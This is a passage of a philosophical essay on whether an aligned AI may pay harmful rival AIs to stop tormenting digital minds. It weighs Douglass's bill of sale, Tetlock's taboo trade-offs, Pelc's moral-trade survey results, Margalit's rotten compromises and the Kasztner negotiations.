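In *Henry C. Wright to Frederick Douglass, December 12, 1846*, Wright, a fellow abolitionist, made a version of this argument and urged Douglass to disown the bill of sale. Douglass had defied the whole United States by escaping, and Wright thought he would lose his moral authority if he accepted freedom from Auld as a purchase. Wright thought it would be better for him to go home as the nation's enemy and dare it to enslave him again, which was "worth running some risk". Douglass expected to lose no influence, and he planned to hold up the papers as proof that a republic founded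 on liberty had charged his friends £150 for his freedom.

Wright was asking Douglass to risk his own freedom for a principle, and Douglass could say no, but if the aligned AI refuses to trade, the rival's victims suffer for the AI's principle. In Williams's story the captives beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, and it would be odd for him to refuse for the sake of his integrity without giving their wishes great weight. The aligned AI also holds its resources on behalf of others, so it may not have commitments of its own in Williams's sense. The people it serves do have such commitments, and they could reasonably tell it to use no more than a certain share of their future resources on trades that prevent cruelty.

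People often feel that some things should have no price. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls these sacred values, and trading one for an ordinary value, such as money, a taboo trade-off. In a study he published with colleagues in 2000, participants judged a hospital director who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs, and they thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him if he took his time.

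These reactions don't clearly count against making a deal with a rival. If freedom from torture is sacred and energy is not, then refusing a deal because it would take too much energy is the taboo trade-off, and accepting it looks more like saving the boy. The haggling may be what disturbs people. Ord suggests that a special currency that could buy only moral services might make people less anxious about mixing sacred and ordinary values, but a rival that wants paperclips would have no use for it.

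Calling something sacred can also be a bargaining tactic. Avishai Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, gives the example of Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, who told the Israeli parliament in 1977 that his nation's soil was holy and not open to bargaining. Calling a demand sacred makes it more believable because the demand is then hard to take back, but Margalit warns that this can lead to deadlock and war. A rival could use the same tactic by calling its cruelty a sacred duty.

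### What people say they would accept

Pelc presented an early draft of his paper on moral trade in January 2025. It reports two survey experiments about swaps like Rebecca and Christopher's.

The first had 2,244 American respondents. Each imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite one. A friend suggested that both give the money to a charity that the respondent had picked, such as a children's hospital. Half of the respondents considered donations to the Democrats and Republicans, and 86.2 percent of them accepted the deal. The other half considered donations to groups for and against abortion rights, and 73 percent accepted. Pelc also asked everyone for the main reason they might hesitate:

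| Main reservation | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| I don't trust Taylor to keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 136 | 155 |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
| None of these | 477 | 382 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,122 |

Practical worries matter more than moral ones overall, as Pelc concludes, but the gap is much smaller for abortion. The two moral reservations make up 18 percent of answers about parties and 29 percent of answers about abortion, where they are more common than distrust of Taylor. Three times as many people worried about betraying their beliefs.

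Before describing the deal, Pelc told some respondents how members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. He expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people significantly less willing to accept. The effect was stronger among those whose answers to a set of moral questions leaned towards deontology, and it disappeared among those who leaned towards consequentialism. Pelc suggests that the comparison may have reminded people of their sacred values, and he cites Tetlock's finding that people reaffirm such values when the values are threatened. He also offers the simpler explanation that people dislike what Congress does.

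Pelc designed the second experiment to make the deal less attractive. He ran it from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. Their money would go to public parks, a cause he chose because few people feel strongly about it. Even so, 83 percent accepted. Strong partisans accepted less often than moderates (78 percent compared with 88), but how partisan the opponent was made almost no difference.

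Pelc's model predicts that keener partisans will find the swap less attractive, and that a keener opponent will make it more attractive. Neither prediction follows from his equations if both sides are sure to keep the deal. Let *γ* be the value a person places on a dollar for their own party. A dollar for the other party is then worth −*γ* to them. Let *α* be the value of a dollar for parks. The person's payoffs are:

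- 0 if both give to their parties
- 200*α* if both give to parks
- 100(*γ* + *α*) if the person cheats and the opponent doesn't
- 100(*α* − *γ*) if the opponent cheats and the person doesn't

If both sides keep the deal, it is worth 200*α* to each, however partisan they are. Stronger partisans lose more by not funding their own side, but they gain exactly as much when their opponents don't fund theirs. Partisanship therefore matters only because someone might cheat. If *α* is 0.5, a kept deal is worth 100. A moderate with a *γ* of 1 would get 150 by cheating and −50 if the opponent cheated, while a zealot with a *γ* of 4.5 would get 500 or −400. If each plans to keep the deal, the moderate should agree when the chance that the opponent will keep it too is above one-third, while the zealot should agree only when that chance is above 80 percent.

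This could explain why strong partisans were less willing, and it fits the finding that distrust was the most common reservation. But the model also implies that a keener opponent is more tempted to cheat, which should make the deal less attractive. The experiment found no evidence of this effect or of the opposite one, which Pelc predicted.

In the draft's first experiment, the link between consequentialism and openness to moral trade was only marginally significant, and in the second there was no link. The introduction nevertheless says that consequentialists were significantly more open to moral trade whatever the issue. Pelc also tested whether imagining a completed trade made people more tolerant of the other party. He found a small change in that direction that was not statistically significant, and wrote that one couldn't conclude that such trades bring opponents together. An undated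 abstract of what appears to be a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, describes the same two experiments but says the evidence suggests that moral trade may reduce polarisation by fostering tolerance. It gives no new figures to support the change.

These results are weak evidence about bargains over atrocities. The $100 was imaginary, so respondents could seem generous without spending anything. All the money would have gone to a good cause and none to Taylor, whereas a rival AI would keep its payment. The swap also had no victims. Even a respondent who thinks abortion is murder was only cancelling out some campaign money, and didn't have to pay anyone who performs abortions or accept that some abortions would continue. If anything, the lower support for the abortion swap suggests that people become more reluctant as the moral stakes rise, though two issues are too few to show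 how quickly.

### Rotten compromises

Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains "a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation". He says we should avoid such compromises "come what may", because cruelty and humiliation treat people as if they weren't human, and morality depends on our shared humanity.

He then calls this an overstatement and accepts a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), in which he presented his book on the subject, repeats the strict version without this exception.

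A deal that completely ends a rival's cruelty isn't rotten by this definition, because it maintains no cruel order. A partial deal is harder to judge. In an earlier example, the aligned AI had enough to offer to stop only four of ten batches of suffering. If it trades only for those four, it remains free to stop the other six in some other way. But the rival might insist on a promise to leave those six alone, which would help maintain them. The American Constitution contained a similar promise, since it required free states to return people who had escaped slavery.

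The Constitution is Margalit's main test case. Its framers accepted slavery in order to form the Union and allowed the import of slaves until 1808. In his lecture, Margalit says that the Union probably weakened slavery more than it helped maintain it. But he thinks the compromise should be judged by what the framers could have believed in good faith at the time, and by how long the enslaved would have had to wait. He limits that wait to one generation, because nobody should have to spend a whole life in misery so that later people can live better. By 2009 he was harsher and compared the acceptance of slavery to a cockroach in the soup, which ruins all of it.

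James Madison defended the 1808 clause by pointing out that the earlier arrangement allowed the import of slaves forever. Margalit says that this comparison breaks his one-generation rule, yet his exception for preventing much worse cruelty requires the same kind of comparison. Compromises over digital minds might have to rely mostly on that exception. If a rival's programs suffer for an hour and then end, phasing them out over a week would sacrifice many generations. If the rival would otherwise carry on for a billion years, the exception would allow this plan, though the rule would still forbid it.

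A compromise can also be rotten because of who signs it. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in return for a promise of peace. Margalit thinks the same concession to a decent German government might have been mistaken but not rotten. He considers Munich rotten because Hitler rejected the idea of shared humanity, a rejection Margalit calls radical evil. He doesn't judge every cruel regime this severely, and a review in Commonweal notes that he finds deals with Stalin more acceptable than deals with Hitler.

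It isn't clear how this applies to an AI. A paperclip maker that ignores suffering doesn't reject shared humanity the way Hitler did, because it was never human and may have no view on who matters. The sadist seems closer to radical evil, but it too may want suffering without a theory about who deserves it.

Some people tried to buy lives from the Nazis. In 1944, while the Germans were deporting up to 12,000 Hungarian Jews a day to Auschwitz, Rezső Kasztner negotiated with the SS officer Adolf Eichmann and paid for 1,684 people to leave for Switzerland. According to *Judging Evil in the Trial of Kastner*, a much larger proposal would have exchanged nearly a million lives for ten thousand trucks. A Kirkus review (1994) of Yehuda Bauer's history of these negotiations calls that description inaccurate. Bauer concluded that Jewish leaders' rescue efforts had "only partial and marginal successes".

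An Israeli judge later said Kasztner had sold his soul to the devil. His accusers said he had failed to warn most Hungarian Jews of what awaited them. An assassin killed him in 1957, and Israel's Supreme Court overturned the judgment the following year.

Eichmann's superiors were radically evil if anyone was, yet it is hard to believe that Kasztner should have let the 1,684 die to avoid dealing with them. Margalit's exception would allow the payment. The accusation that Kasztner withheld a warning is more serious, because his silence could have made the other deportations easier. Paying in trucks would have raised a different problem, since an army could use them. Similarly, a rival might ask an aligned AI to hide what was happening to the remaining victims, or to pay with something that would help capture more of them.

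*Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) calls compromises "dirty" when people ought to make them even though they involve doing wrong. Many partial deals with a cruel rival would fit this description better than Margalit's. The aligned AI would be right to sign such a deal, but would still owe something to the victims it left behind, such as continued efforts to free them.

Asked in 2009 about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, Margalit said that a deal might be acceptable under coercion but not otherwise. This could mean that an aligned AI may pay the racketeer, which is coercing it, but not the manufacturer, which isn't. That is the opposite of a policy designed to discourage threats. Both positions can make sense, because someone who gives in to a threat may deserve little blame and still encourage more threats.

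### Paying the one who deserves it least

When the aligned AI pays ten harmful rivals 300 each, forty harmless ones get nothing. This seems unfair, whether or not it gives the forty an incentive to change.

Douglass's answer to part of this complaint was that his friends paid Auld to let go of something they valued more, not because Auld deserved the money. Similarly, the aligned AI's payment doesn't imply that the recipient deserves it. If the AI gave the 300 to a deserving rival instead, the victims would suffer for the sake of fairness.

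But the payment may be more than the manufacturer needs. Its painless method costs it 200. If it gets exactly 200, it is no better off than before, and its harmless rivals have little to envy. If it gets 600, it profits by 400 from having been dangerous. The complaint about desert applies mainly to that profit, so the aligned AI has a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to bargain for a lower price. If the manufacturer won't accept less than 600, the aligned AI should probably still pay, because the victims would lose much more from a refusal than the harmless rivals lose by seeing an undeserved profit.

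Paying the sadist is harder to defend, even if it receives only 200, which would leave it no better off. Few people would say it was entitled to enjoy torture in the first place, and by that standard it deserves none of the 200. Victoria's deal with Paul avoids this problem because her money goes to the world's poor. An aligned AI could look for a good cause that its rival also values, but the sadist may not value any.

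### People the deal leaves out

A trade has a moral externality if it makes the world better or worse according to the moral views of someone outside the trade. Victoria's deal with Paul has a positive externality for everyone else who cares about animals. Ord accepts that moral trades can also have negative ones, and that they aren't guaranteed to improve the world by the moral views of anyone but the traders. He thinks the bad effects are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part.

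That condition might fail if a few powerful AIs make all the deals. Suppose an aligned AI that cares mostly about suffering compensates its rival for replacing wild animals with robots that feel nothing. Both AIs gain by their own standards. Tomasik's deep ecologists, who want wild nature left as it is, would be horrified, but they have nothing to offer and no part in the negotiations.

If there are objective moral truths, a trade could also make the world worse by the correct moral view, even if nobody holds that view. Ord thinks this is unlikely, because our moral views probably cluster around the truth, and satisfying them should usually bring us closer to it. This argument supports trades between Victoria and Paul, who are both trying to do right. It gives less support to a trade with a paperclip maker, because the paperclip maker's goals were never an attempt to find out what is right,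 so only the other side's values are evidence that the trade is good.

The victims are the most important people missing from the negotiations. Margalit notes that the people who suffer under a rotten compromise are usually not a party to it. For example, Czechoslovakia's representatives came to Munich, but the four powers wouldn't let them take part.

A deal can be acceptable even when the victim has no part in negotiating it. Frederick Douglass's friends raised his ransom without asking him, and he accepted it gladly. If a deal ends some minds' suffering and hurts nobody else, the aligned AI can reasonably assume those minds would agree to it.

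An aligned AI can't assume that everyone affected would agree to a deal that moves the suffering to someone else. Suppose a payment frees 100 minds, and the rival uses part of it to inflict the same suffering on 30 others who would have been safe. If none of the 130 could know in advance which group they would be in, all of them would have a reason to agree, because the deal cuts each one's chance of suffering from 77 percent to 23 percent. But if the 30 are already living somewhere the rival has yet to reach, they know the deal can only hurt them. A consequentialist might still accept the deal. A deontologist could reply that the aligned AI would be using the 30 as a means to free the others, which only the 30 could permit.

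If the painless method creates no minds at all, the minds it prevents might include some that would have suffered and still been glad to exist. Nobody can ask them, so the aligned AI would have to decide how much suffering makes a life not worth starting.

### When the rival wants very little

The objections so far have been that the aligned AI gives its rival too much, but it might also be wrong to give too little or to attach conditions. Suppose the rival's own welfare matters, and a few hundred dollars would satisfy nearly all its wants, as with Forethought's risk-averse AI. An aligned AI that owned whole galaxies could easily give the rival that money unconditionally. If it withheld the money until the rival obeyed, it would seem to be treating the rival like a hungry person who must work for bread.

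Whether a trade is exploitative depends largely on what one side asks of the other. Demanding a day's work from a hungry person in return for food can be exploitation, because the person doesn't owe anyone that work. But the rival, if it has duties at all, already has a duty not to torture anyone, so asking it to stop doesn't take away anything it had a right to keep.

An unconditional gift could also leave the aligned AI with nothing to bargain with. A gift of $394 would raise the score of Forethought's example AI to about 0.98 out of a possible 1, so no further payment could add more than about 0.02. If stopping a harmful project would lower its score by 0.05, the example AI would have stopped in exchange for the original $394, but after the gift it would refuse any offer and keep harming the project's victims.

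A smaller gift would avoid this. With $50, the example AI's score would be about 0.39, so there would still be plenty to offer it in return for restraint. Margalit describes a reason for such generosity from the Talmud. For the sake of peace, a stronger party may give up part of what it could win to show that it takes the other side's claim seriously. If a rival has modest wants and no harmful project, the aligned AI has no victims to bargain for and little excuse for making the rival earn what it needs.
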